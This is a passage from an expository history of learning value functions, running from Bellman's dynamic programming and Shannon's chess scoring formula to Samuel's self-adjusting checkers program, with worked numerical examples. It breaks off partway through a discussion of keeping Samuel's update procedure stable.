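# Learning value functions from successive predictions: from Shannon and Samuel to Sutton's 1988 paper

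## What a value function is and why it must be approximated

A value function assigns each situation a number that estimates how well things will go from there. Chess programs use these estimates to choose moves, and industrial controllers use them to choose settings whose effects will show only later. Value functions are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards how to act. They are equally central to dynamic programming, the older mathematical method that supplies much of reinforcement learning's theory.

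For most problems nobody knows the true values, so a program has to estimate them. It can do so by comparing its predictions at successive moments. If a player likes a position but dislikes the one reached three moves later, the player has reason to lower the first estimate before the game ends. This approach developed from Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a program could score chess positions. Arthur Samuel then wrote a checkers program that corrected its own scores, and in 1988 Richard Sutton generalized the approach under the name temporal-difference learning.

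### Choices whose results come late

Suppose a firm owns a prototype. It can sell the prototype now for 5 units of money or send it for a year of testing, which brings in nothing. If the test succeeds, which happens half the time, the firm can sell the approved product for 10. If the test fails, the firm gets the prototype back and faces the same choice.

Each of the three situations (prototype in hand, under test, approved) is a *state*, a description of everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Selling and testing are *actions*, and the money is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. "Always sell the prototype" is one policy, and "test until approved" is another.

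In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, the mathematician Richard Bellman (1954) explained why policies of this form are the right thing to look for. A planner only needs to know what to do in the current state, not the whole sequence of decisions in advance. The obvious alternative is to list every possible sequence and work out the return from each, but five choices at each of ten stages already give almost ten million sequences. Chance adds a further problem, because the right tenth decision depends on how the first nine turned out.

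The firm still has to weigh 5 now against a possible 10 later. The usual device is a *discount factor*, written γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives t steps in the future counts γᵗ times its face value, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say that γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or simply as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. The value of γ can change which action is best. In one of their examples, which has three possible actions, the second is best when γ is 0.9 and the first is best when γ is 0.2.

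### The Bellman equation

Everything after the first term in that sum is γ times another sum of the same kind, which starts one step later. So the value V(s) of a state s under a fixed policy satisfies

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E means the average over whatever chance may do. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. There is one such equation for each state, and for the firm one can solve them by hand.

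Let γ be 0.9. An approved product is worth 10 under either policy. If the firm always sells its prototypes, a prototype is worth 5, and a device under test is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 5) = 6.75. If the firm always tests, the two unknown values depend on each other:

V(prototype) = 0.9 × V(test)

V(test) = 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × V(prototype)) = 4.5 + 0.45 × V(prototype)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(prototype) = 4.05 + 0.405 × V(prototype), so a prototype is worth 4.05 / 0.595, or about 6.81, and a device under test about 7.56. Testing is the better policy. A state's value depends on the policy as well as the state, so the value of a device under test rises from 6.75 to 7.56 when the policy changes in other states, even though the firm has no decision to make during the test.

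To find the best policy directly, one replaces the fixed action by the best available one:

V*(s) = max E[r + γV*(s′)]

with the maximum taken over the actions open in s. Behind this second equation lies what Bellman called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. The values 6.81, 7.56 and 10 satisfy the equation, since testing a prototype yields 0.9 × 7.56 = 6.81 and selling it yields only 5. With a discount factor below about 0.82 the comparison comes out the other way and the firm should sell.

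Large problems cannot be solved by substitution, so Bellman proposed successive approximation. One version starts with any guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round computes a state's estimate from the estimates for the states that come next. If the initial guess is zero for every state, the estimates for the prototype are 5, 5, 6.08, 6.08, 6.51 and so on, approaching 6.81. The other version starts with a guess at the policy. If the firm's initial policy is "always sell", a prototype is worth 5 and a device under test is worth 6.75. Testing the prototype just once would then bring 0.9 × 6.75 = 6.08, which is more than 5, so the firm should switch to testing it. For an allocation problem, Bellman showed that values improved in this way never fall from one round to the next.

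A short rule can sometimes replace the value function. In another of Bellman's problems, a fragile machine can dig in either of two gold mines, and each attempt may break it permanently. To choose a mine, it is enough to compare the immediate expected gain with the immediate expected loss in each. But Bellman also reported a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro, in which a rule of this kind gives wrong answers for a more complicated decision process.

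Control engineers usually work with costs instead of the rewards used in reinforcement learning. They call the value function the *cost-to-go*, write it J, and look for the action that minimises it. In *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas states the Bellman equation with a minimum over the expected sum of the immediate cost and the cost-to-go of the next state. The mathematics is the same, because treating each reward as a negative cost turns V into −J and the maximum into a minimum. The firm's best plan then has a cost-to-go of −6.81.

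### Why a table of values fails

Dynamic programming in its plain form needs a table with an entry for every state, so three states need three entries. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. If each variable can take 100 values, one variable gives 100 states, two give 10,000 and three give a million. In 1957 Bellman called this growth the "curse of dimensionality". Dynamic programming had avoided the explosion in the number of decision sequences, but it still faced this one in the number of states.

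Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions (Schaeffer et al., 2007, *Checkers Is Solved*). A computer that handled a billion positions a second would need some 16,000 years for a single pass through a table with an entry for each. Bellman (1965) nevertheless expected that dynamic programming would "in all probability" determine optimal play for the entire game, and he was partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game, as dynamic programming does, and obtained exact results for all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with ten pieces or fewer, or about one position in 13 million. For the rest, they searched forward from the opening and skipped every position that could not affect the outcome. They proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw without finding a value for most positions.

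*Function approximation* instead replaces the table with a formula that has a modest number of adjustable coefficients. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) tried this early, in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*. Their machines ran out of fast memory at three state variables, so they proposed using more computing time to save "memory capacity, which does not exist". They wrote the value function as a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing degree, and stored only the weights.

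The difficulty was to find the weights without first tabulating the function. Bellman and Dreyfus used a known integration formula that needs the function at only a few carefully placed points. At each stage the program computed the values at those points, turned them into weights, and used the weights to work out the value of any other state that the next stage called for. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables (their own table has 55, by a slip, where the correct count is 66):

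| State variables | Grid points (100 per variable) | Weights, degree 5 | Weights, degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 21 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 56 | 286 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 126 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 10,000,000,000 | 252 | 3,003 |

Their numerical test had a single state variable, where a table would have worked just as well. The polynomial values agreed with those from an ordinary grid to within 0.014, on a function that ranged from 0 to almost 9. For four and five variables they gave only the number of weights, which assumes that a low-degree polynomial fits the function. That assumption is plausible for smooth physical quantities but much less so for a board game, where moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. The method also requires the system's equations in advance and computes values from them instead of learning from experience.

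### Approximators and how to adjust them

The formula of Bellman and Dreyfus is an instance of a *linear approximator*. One describes a state by a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, its *features*, and estimates the value as a weighted sum:

V̂(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Bellman and Dreyfus used polynomials of the state variable as features. For a board game, the features might be the number of pieces on each side and the number of moves available. A program can learn the weights.

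It can learn them by *gradient steps*. One measures the error on an example, works out how the squared error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces it fastest. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, found that for a weighted sum this calculation is very simple. If e is the desired output minus the actual output, the derivative of e² with respect to weight wⱼ is −2exⱼ. The step is therefore

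new wⱼ = old wⱼ + α × e × xⱼ

where α is a small positive number, the step size. This is the Widrow–Hoff rule.

Suppose a state has features 1, 2 and −1, all three weights are 1, and the desired output is 5. The prediction is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so the error is 3. With a step size of α = 0.1, the weights change by 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, to 1.3, 1.6 and 0.7. The new prediction is 1.3 + 3.2 − 0.7 = 3.8, and the error falls to 1.2. A step size of one sixth would have removed the error, and any step size above one third would have made it larger in magnitude.

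Widrow and Hoff applied the rule in Adaline, a machine about the size of a lunch pail. An operator set a crude letter on a grid of sixteen switches, set the desired answer on another switch, and turned the knobs that held the seventeen weights until the error was zero. The operator then moved on to the next letter. The machine kept everything it had learned in the weights and stored no examples.

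In a weighted sum, each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are, which limits the value functions it can represent. Suppose a state is worth 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. No weights fit, because if each feature is worth 1 alone, the two together must be worth 2. A *multilayer network* removes this limit by adding hidden units between the features and the output. Each hidden unit passes its own weighted sum of the features through a curved function, and the output is a weighted sum of the results.

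Networks of Adalines were harder to adapt than Widrow and Hoff had expected, because the operator's switch supplies a desired output for the network as a whole but not for its hidden units. Three decades later, in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, Widrow and Lehr reviewed three successive rules for networks of Adalines, as well as backpropagation, an efficient way to compute how each weight in a multilayer network affects the output error.

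### The credit-assignment problem

The trouble with hidden units is a case of what Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, named the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, and a learning program must divide the credit for that result among the vast number of internal decisions that went into it. Minsky argued that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only when the decisions are largely independent of one another, and that systems of that kind can solve only weak problems.

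Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg designed to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. On very simple tasks it took about a thousand times as long as chance would have. Minsky argued that an instruction is useful only as part of a group, so credit given to single instructions is misplaced.

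The temporal question is which of the forty moves in a lost game was the mistake. The structural question is which weights should change when the estimate they produced is wrong. For a single weighted sum, the Widrow–Hoff rule answers the structural question by changing each weight in proportion to its own input. Backpropagation answers it for multilayer networks. Neither method answers the temporal question, because both need a desired output for each example, and no such output is available when reward is delayed. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the learner finds out the immediate reward and the next state, but never which action would have been best in the long run. Bertsekas similarly notes that there is no ready-made set of states paired with their true costs-to-go to which one could fit a network.

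Minsky's own remedy was to break a task into subgoals and reward each one, and he doubted that gradual statistical learning should play a central part in intelligent machines. The value function instead turns a distant result into a signal at every step. When the firm's device passes its test, no money has come in yet, but the discounted value of the new state is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1.44 above the 7.56 predicted a year earlier. When the device fails, the discounted value is 0.9 × 6.81 = 6.13, which is 1.44 below. These gaps are called temporal-difference errors, and they average to zero here because the values are correct. When the estimates are wrong, the average is generally not zero, and a program can learn from these gaps in place of the error that Widrow and Hoff's operator read from a meter.

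## Shannon's scoring function for chess positions

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, explained how a computer could judge a chess position long before the game ends. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) called the problem "perhaps of no practical importance" but hoped a solution would help with more important ones, such as routing telephone calls and translating languages. Answers to such problems range from good to bad instead of being simply right or wrong.

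Shannon first defined a chess position as the arrangement of the pieces together with whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), what the last move was (which affects en passant captures) and how long ago the last capture or pawn move was (because of the fifty-move drawing rule). A position defined this way is a state in the sense used above, except that it does not account for the rule about repeated positions, which Shannon ignored for simplicity.

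Chess involves no chance and no hidden information, so under perfect play every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. An exact evaluation function f would give these positions +1, 0 or −1 respectively. A machine that could compute f would only need to try each legal move and choose the one with the best value.

Some games have such a function. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The function uses the pile sizes written in binary, one below another. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play, and otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 5 and 7 are 011, 101 and 111, and the last column has three ones, so the player to move can win. Taking one match from the pile of seven leaves 011, 101 and 110, which makes every column even and puts the opponent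 in a losing position. Shannon knew of a machine that played Nim perfectly, but thought that chess, with its complicated and arbitrary rules, would probably never have such a simple formula.

### Why a computer cannot calculate to the end

Without a formula, a program could in principle follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and forty give 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine handling one line every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. In fact, 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, far longer than he stated, but either figure makes the search impractical.

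The other exact method is a dictionary that lists the right move for every position. It would have far fewer entries than there are lines of play, because many lines lead to the same position. Shannon estimated the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³ by counting the ways to arrange all 32 pieces on the board. This dictionary is the chess version of the table of values from the previous section, and it would be about 2 × 10²² times as large as the one for checkers.

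### A score made from rules of thumb

Good players judge positions without calculating to the end, and chess books summarize their experience in rules. A queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. The side with more freedom to move usually has the better game, and certain arrangements of pawns are weak. Shannon combined these rules into an illustrative formula:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

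Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 if White has a queen and Black has none. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D counts doubled pawns, which share a file (column) with another pawn of their colour. S counts backward pawns, which have fallen behind their neighbours and cannot easily be protected by another pawn. I counts isolated pawns, which have no friendly pawn on either adjacent file. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 is larger than all the other terms combined, so checkmate decides the score.

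Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. Neither side can capture anything. The kings cancel out, and the other terms are:

| Feature | White | Black | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Knights | 0 | 1 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
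| Legal moves | 20 | 17 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | +1.8 |

White is ahead by the equivalent of nearly two pawns. The formula is a linear approximator whose features are the differences between the two sides. The weights for the pieces came from chess lore, and Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as "merely the writer's rough estimate". In *A Chess-Playing Machine*, a popular version of the paper, Shannon (1950) wrote that the weights for features such as mobility and king safety would have to draw on the knowledge of chess masters.

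Shannon thought the approximate function should have many possible values, even though the exact one has only three. With two perfect players, either one would resign at once or they would agree to a draw. For players who make mistakes, an extra queen means an easy win and an extra pawn a difficult one. The exact function gives a position's value under the best policies, whereas a graded score is closer to its value under the policies that real players follow. But Shannon's score is in pawns and does not predict how often White will win, so one could not tell from a record of results alone that +1.8 was too high.

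### Minimax

The simplest way to use the score is to try each legal move and choose the one that leads to the highest f, but this ignores the opponent's reply. Shannon therefore assumed that Black would choose the reply that makes f as low as possible, so White should choose the move that leaves the highest score after that reply. This procedure is called minimax.

Shannon illustrated it with a tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The nine scores below are invented, but they lead to the same three minima as Shannon's example:

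| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +2 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +3 | −7 |
| C | 0, +5, −6 | −6 |

The program first scores the nine positions at the end of the tree. It then takes the lowest score in each row, because Black chooses the reply, and the highest of these three numbers, because White chooses the move. The highest is +1, for move A, so White plays A and +1 becomes the backed-up score of the current position. Move B could lead to +9, but only if Black chose a reply that helped White.

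For two moves by each side, the program calculates

max min max min f

starting with Black's last reply and working back to White's first move. The order matters because each player chooses after seeing the previous move. If V is the exact value and P″ is the position after one move and one reply, then V(P) = max min V(P″). This is the Bellman equation with the opponent's worst reply in place of the average over chance. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, describe minimax search as dynamic programming for problems of this worst-case kind. Shannon's search substitutes the approximate f for V after a few moves.

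John von Neumann's original minimax used exact values from the end of the game. The Chess Programming Wiki credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with suggesting in 1948 that a program apply minimax to estimates a few moves ahead. Shannon, who listed Wiener's book among the references, worked the idea out as a program. One part makes a move on a stored board, six each list the moves of one kind of piece, one combines these lists, one calculates f, and a master program does the maximizing and minimizing. Shannon estimated that searching three moves deep would need only about 3,000 bits of memory for positions and temporary results, because the program can discard most scores as soon as it has compared them.

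### Quiet positions and selected lines

Shannon called a strategy "type A" if it examines every line of play to a fixed depth. Three moves by each side produce about 10⁹ positions. Even at one microsecond per position, which Shannon considered very optimistic, a machine using this strategy would take more than 16 minutes per move and still play badly.

One reason is that the scoring formula makes no sense in the middle of an exchange. Suppose each side in the example above also had a queen, and White has just captured Black's. The piece count puts White another nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. A search that stopped there would make a worthless capture look excellent. Shannon considered adding terms to f for exchanges in progress, but thought it better to follow the captures to the end before applying the formula.

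Shannon divides the work between search and a scoring formula. The search handles captures, checks and threats, which take effect within a few moves. The formula covers advantages that outlast the lines the program can calculate, such as a sound pawn formation or a rook on an open file. Shannon's longer list of features leaves out forks and discovered checks because a search can find them.

Shannon's "type B" strategy adds two functions to the program. The first, g(P), tests whether a position is quiet. In a rough version, g is 1 if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks are possible. Otherwise it is 0. The program follows each line until g is 0, but for at least two moves and at most about ten.

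The second function, h(P, M), rates how worthwhile it is to examine move M in position P. Checks, captures and attacks get high ratings, defensive moves get middling ones, and most other moves get low ones. The required rating rises with depth, so the program considers all of its own first moves but only the more forceful continuations. Shannon modeled this selective search on human experts. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master who thought aloud about a position examined 16 lines and only 44 positions. Because it relies on h, the program may discard a move that only looks bad, such as leaving a piece open to capture when the opponent cannot safely take it.

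Early programmers favoured type B. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's article *Claude Shannon*, faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger from the 1970s, and most programs are still closer to type A. Gundawar and colleagues, however, see a shift towards type B over the years. According to both sources, either kind of search needs a score for the positions where it stops.

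### Who sets the weights

Shannon pointed out that changing the coefficients would change the machine's style. Large penalties for positional weaknesses, for example, would produce a positional player. In this design, a person has to change the coefficients. Shannon wrote that the design's chief weakness was that "the machine will not learn by mistakes". In an appendix, he wrote that "some experimental procedure" should determine the relative weights, but he did not give one.

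The paper briefly proposes a way for the program to learn. A higher-level program could make small changes to the terms and coefficients of f, depending on the results of earlier games, and keep the values that gave the highest percentage of wins. Shannon believed a self-improving program was possible but thought the methods known so far were not "very practical".

Shannon did not explain the difficulty, but a rough calculation shows how large it was. If changing one coefficient raised the proportion of wins from 50 to 52 per cent, the improvement would be barely distinguishable from chance after 2,500 games, when the standard error, ignoring draws, is one percentage point. Shannon estimated that the type A machine would need about ten hours for its half of each game, so testing this one change would take nearly three years. Each game also gives only a single result, which does not identify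 the positions that the formula misjudged. Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem eleven years later.

A person could also estimate the weights from games that others had played. In the same year Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, defined the value of a kind of position as

(w − b) / (w + d + b)

where w, d and b are the numbers of White wins, draws and Black wins that followed from it. Unlike a score in pawns, this is an average of final results, so it estimates a value function under the policies of the masters who played the games. At the twentieth move, an extra pawn was worth 0.27 to White or 0.21 to Black. Among 380 games with level material at that stage, the average result rose almost in a straight line with the advantage in mobility.

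For individual games the predictions were much weaker. On Slater's measure, sorting games at random into wins, draws and losses gave 89 error points per hundred games. Predicting from mobility reduced this to 63, and using mobility and material together reduced it to 55. Some of the remaining error came from the players, who often lost or drew positions they should have won. Slater's method could improve on guesses like Shannon's weight of 0.1 for mobility, but it required human games and a person to analyse them, and the program still learned nothing from playing.

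Shannon never built a chess program that learned. His paper mentions a plan to try a simple strategy on one of the computers then under construction. He did build a chess machine, Endgame, but it could demonstrate only the last few moves of a game, according to MIT News' *Shannon collection shows wit and whimsy*. His learning machine of 1950 was a magnetic mouse that searched a maze for a target.

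For decades, the strongest chess programs used evaluation functions designed by people. *PAWN* (2026) traces these functions through Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to Stockfish, which still used one when it lost to AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaZero had learned its evaluations by playing against itself.

Shannon's design nevertheless offered a way to check the weights without using the final result. A program can apply f directly to the current position, and it can also search ahead to get a backed-up score for the same position. If the direct score is +3 and the backed-up score is +1, the direct score was probably too high, because the backed-up score takes account of the next few moves. Shannon's program used the backed-up score only to choose a move. Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that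 used the gap between two such scores to adjust its weights during play.

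## How Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own scoring function

Arthur Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952, for the IBM 701 computer. In 1955 he wrote a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. He did this work in his spare time. He preferred checkers to chess because the simpler rules of checkers let him concentrate on the learning.

The program chose its moves by Shannon's method, a minimax search with a weighted sum of features as the score. Samuel measured search depth in *plies*, where one ply is a move by one side. In the opening the program looked at least three plies ahead. It went further if the last move had been a capture, if the next one would be, or if an exchange was possible. This rule was Samuel's version of Shannon's test for quiet positions. The search had to stop at twenty plies because the program ran out of memory. Samuel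 usually limited it to about 30 seconds a move.

Samuel tried two ways of making a checkers program learn from its games. In *rote learning*, the program stores the scores of individual positions and keeps its scoring formula unchanged. In *learning by generalization*, it discards the positions and changes the formula.

### Rote learning

Rote learning needs a reasonable scoring formula to start with. Samuel used one with four terms. In decreasing order of importance, they were the advantage in pieces, the squares on which an arriving piece could be captured for nothing, mobility, and a mixture of centre control and advancement. To choose the weights, he had the program follow published games between masters. He counted the legal moves it rated below the masters' moves (L) and above them (H), and calculated (L − H)/(L + H). A program that always rated the master's move highest would score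 1. The sets of weights he tried scored between 0.2 and about 0.6, and he kept the best.

As the program then played, it saved every position it met together with its backed-up score. Suppose that in one game it reaches position P, searches three plies ahead and gets a score of +4. In a later game it searches three plies ahead from another position, Q, and finds P at the edge of the search. It uses the saved +4, which already takes account of three plies beyond P, instead of applying the formula to P directly. If that score decides the move, Q's score rests on six plies, although the program has only searched three. The program saves Q too, and a third game may produce a nine-ply score from it.

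Using the extra depth took almost no extra time. On the IBM 704, to which Samuel had moved the program in 1954, looking up a saved position took 2.3 milliseconds, and scoring it with four terms took 2.4. But only the line of play through P gains the extra depth, and the other lines from Q still end after three plies unless they also lead to saved positions.

This is close to Bellman's successive approximation, except that the program revises a position's estimate only when a game reaches that position. Researchers now call it *bootstrapping* when a learner bases one of its estimates on another.

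Samuel also found that a program using stored scores might not finish a game it could win. Two kings against one is a win from practically every arrangement of the pieces. Once the program has stored all these arrangements as wins, every move leads to a winning score, and it may move its kings around forever. Samuel gave the program what he called a "sense of direction" by slightly reducing the magnitude of a score each time it was carried back one ply. If a win scores 100 and the reduction is 1 per ply, a win five plies away scores 95 and a win nine plies away scores 91, so the program chooses the faster win. Losses at the same distances score −95 and −91, so a losing program chooses the slower loss. A discount factor below 1 also favors faster wins and slower losses. Samuel thought the device was very important even without learning, and wrote that several of his early attempts at learning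 had failed because they did not handle direction properly.

The other practical problem was storage. The program turned every position round so that Black was to move, which nearly halved the number to save. It stored the positions on magnetic tape, sorted by the number of pieces and other properties. To decide which positions to keep, it gave each one an age. About every 20 moves, when the program merged new positions into the tape, it raised all the ages by one. Whenever it used a position, it halved that position's age, which Samuel called refreshing. It deleted any position that reached a maximum age.

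Samuel set the starting age and the maximum arbitrarily. With a starting age of 4 and a maximum of 16, a position that never came up again lasted 12 merges, or about 240 moves. One that came up at age 12 dropped back to 6 and lasted at least another 200 moves. Samuel devised this scheme after "reflections as to the frailty of human memories" and found it very effective. When one group of positions still grew too large, the program deleted those whose scores were based on the fewest plies.

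### A formula with replaceable terms

In rote learning, a stored score doesn't help with a position that differs by even a single piece. Learning by generalization avoids this limit. It also required only 650 instructions, compared with 1,500 for rote learning, and used 500 words of working memory however long the program played.

The formula for these experiments had 16 active terms, which the program chose from a list of 38 Samuel had supplied. Each term was the difference between the two sides on some feature of the board. One counted the squares a side could move to. Another counted a side's kings on the eight central squares. A third counted a side's men in the fifth and sixth rows minus those in the third and fourth. Some terms reflected the concepts of checkers experts, while Samuel had found others "more or less by accident".

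Of the 38 terms, 27 were simple ones of this kind and the rest were combinations. For a pair of features A and B, each reduced to 1 or 0, Samuel defined four combined terms: both present, only A, only B, and neither. These let a weighted sum represent some patterns that it otherwise cannot. For example, weights of 1 on "only A" and "only B" give a value of 1 when exactly one of the two features is present, and 0 otherwise. The 27 simple terms would have given 1,404 combinations, far too many to use at once, so Samuel tried only a few. In his 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel thought a technique based on tables was much superior to the weighted sum.

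The program calculated the advantage in pieces separately from the 16 terms, with kings and ordinary men in the ratio of three to two, and never changed its weight. Samuel regarded this term as part of the program's instructions, because it defined the task. If the term had had the opposite sign, the program would have become better and better at "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. The program learned by making successive scores agree, and they would have agreed perfectly if the formula only counted the squares on the board. Samuel pointed out this problem in a footnote and relied on the fixed piece term to prevent it.

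### Alpha and Beta

Samuel first had a single program learn while it played both sides, with little success. He then divided it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its scoring formula after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. Alpha played against both Beta and people.

After each game between Alpha and Beta, a neutral part of the program decides which player has won or, if the game stopped early, which is ahead. If Alpha has won or is ahead, Beta receives a copy of Alpha's formula, so Alpha's next opponent is as good as Alpha. If Beta has won or is ahead, Alpha gets a black mark. After three black marks, the program treats Alpha as being on the wrong track and sets the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero. Samuel thought of learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks, where a program that only climbed could get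 stuck. The drastic change gave Alpha a chance to leave such a peak.

This part of the design resembles Shannon's proposal to choose weights by the results of games. But Samuel's program used wins and losses only to decide which formula to keep and when to abandon one. It made the adjustments by comparing scores during play. In the first test series, each side made about 34 moves per game, and some 20 moves in each game led to adjustments.

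### Delta

To adjust the formula after a move, Alpha needs a measure of how good its last score was. Samuel saw a logical difficulty, because the only available measure was the same formula that the program was supposed to improve. He answered that the formula matters less the further ahead the program searches. Even a crude formula will register a lost piece if the search reaches the capture, so a backed-up score can correct a direct one.

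At each of its turns, Alpha applies the formula directly to the position on the board and saves the result, along with the contribution of every term. At its next turn, after its own move and the opponent's reply, it searches ahead from the new position and calculates

delta = backed-up score of the current position − saved score of the earlier position

If delta is positive, the earlier score was probably too low, so the terms that contributed positively to it should have had more weight and those that contributed negatively should have had less. If delta is negative, the opposite holds, although Samuel noted that Alpha might instead have scored the position correctly and then chosen a bad move.

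Samuel wrote that he was trying to make the score of the current position "look like that calculated for the terminal board position" of the most likely line of play. If the program could do this perfectly, he wrote, scoring the current position would be equivalent to searching to the end of the game.

Delta is a temporal-difference error with no reward between the two predictions, except that the later prediction comes from a search. Sutton (1988) called the checkers program the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method. In their textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*, Sutton and Barto count Samuel among the first to effectively use what is now called temporal-difference learning.

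### From delta to new weights

For every term, Samuel's program keeps a running record of how often the sign of the term's contribution matches the sign of delta. It then recalculates all the weights from these records, rather than adding a correction to each one.

The record is a number C between −1 and +1, which Samuel called a correlation coefficient. After each usable move the program updates it by a formula equivalent to

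new C = old C + (m − old C) / N

where m is +1 if the two signs match and −1 if they differ. A term that contributes nothing to the earlier score keeps its old C. If a term matches delta 70 per cent of the time, its C settles near 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In an ordinary average, N would be the number of times the program had used the term. Samuel changed this at both ends:

- For a new term, N is 16 from the start. With an ordinary average, C would jump to +1 or −1 after a single move and might fall to 0 after the next. With N at 16 the first move shifts it by only one sixteenth, as if the term had already been in use for some time without showing any correlation.
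- N stays at 16 until the program has used the term 32 times, then at 32 until 64 times, and so on, but it never exceeds 256. Under this limit recent moves always count more than old ones, and the influence of any one move halves after about 177 further uses.

Using powers of two also saved time, because a binary computer can divide by them by shifting digits.

The term with the largest correlation C then gets a fixed maximum weight, and the others get smaller weights according to their own C. All the weights are powers of two. Under Samuel's rule, if the ratio of two terms' correlations is at least n and less than n + 1, the ratio of their weights is 2ⁿ. When a term's C turns negative, the program reverses the sign of its weight.

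The weights that Samuel printed after 42 games do not fit this rule. Their exponents are proportional to the correlation C. The leading term has a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of magnitude 2¹⁸, and the twelfth has a correlation of 0.10 and a weight of magnitude 2⁴. The first weight is 16,384 times as large as the twelfth, but under the rule it would be 16 times as large.

The records also determine which terms stay in the formula. After each move, the active term with the lowest C gets a mark against it. When a term has eight marks, the program moves it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaces it with the term at the top. On average, the program replaces one term every eight moves, so with 22 terms in reserve, a removed term returns after 176 moves. Samuel could then remove terms that the program kept rejecting and write new ones.

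### One move worked through

Suppose the formula has only two adjustable terms, mobility and centre control, and neither side is ahead in pieces. The maximum weight is 16. Mobility has a correlation of 0.40 and centre control has a correlation of 0.13. Their ratio is just over 3, so centre control gets a weight of 16/2³ = 2.

At its last turn Alpha was ahead by 2 in mobility and behind by 4 in centre control. It saved a score of 16 × 2 + 2 × (−4) = 24. Now, one move and one reply later, the advantage in mobility has gone and Alpha is behind by 3 in the centre. The search finds nothing that would change this, so the backed-up score is 2 × (−3) = −6. Delta is −6 − 24 = −30, and with N at 16 the update goes as follows:

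| | Mobility | Centre control |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the saved score | +32 | −8 |
| Same sign as delta? | No | Yes |
| Old C | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Calculation | 0.40 − 1.40/16 | 0.13 + 0.87/16 |
| New C | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Old weight | 16 | 2 |
| New weight | 16 | 8 |

Mobility keeps the maximum weight because it still has the larger correlation. The ratio has fallen to about 1.7, so centre control now gets half the maximum instead of an eighth. With the new weights the earlier position scores 32 − 32 = 0 instead of 24.

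The current position's score has also changed, from −6 to −24, because the program computes both scores with the same formula, so the gap between them has narrowed only from 30 to 24. The target here changes with the weights, whereas in the Widrow–Hoff machine the operator's switch kept the desired output fixed while the weights changed.

### Keeping the procedure stable

The moving target caused trouble in Samuel's first experiments. Suppose Alpha has just adjusted its weights but saves the present position's score under the old weights, −6. At its next turn, it will compare that score with a new backed-up score. If the position stays much the same, the search will return −24 under the new weights, and delta will be −18. This difference comes entirely from the last adjustment, but the program will treat it as another error and give centre control still more weight.

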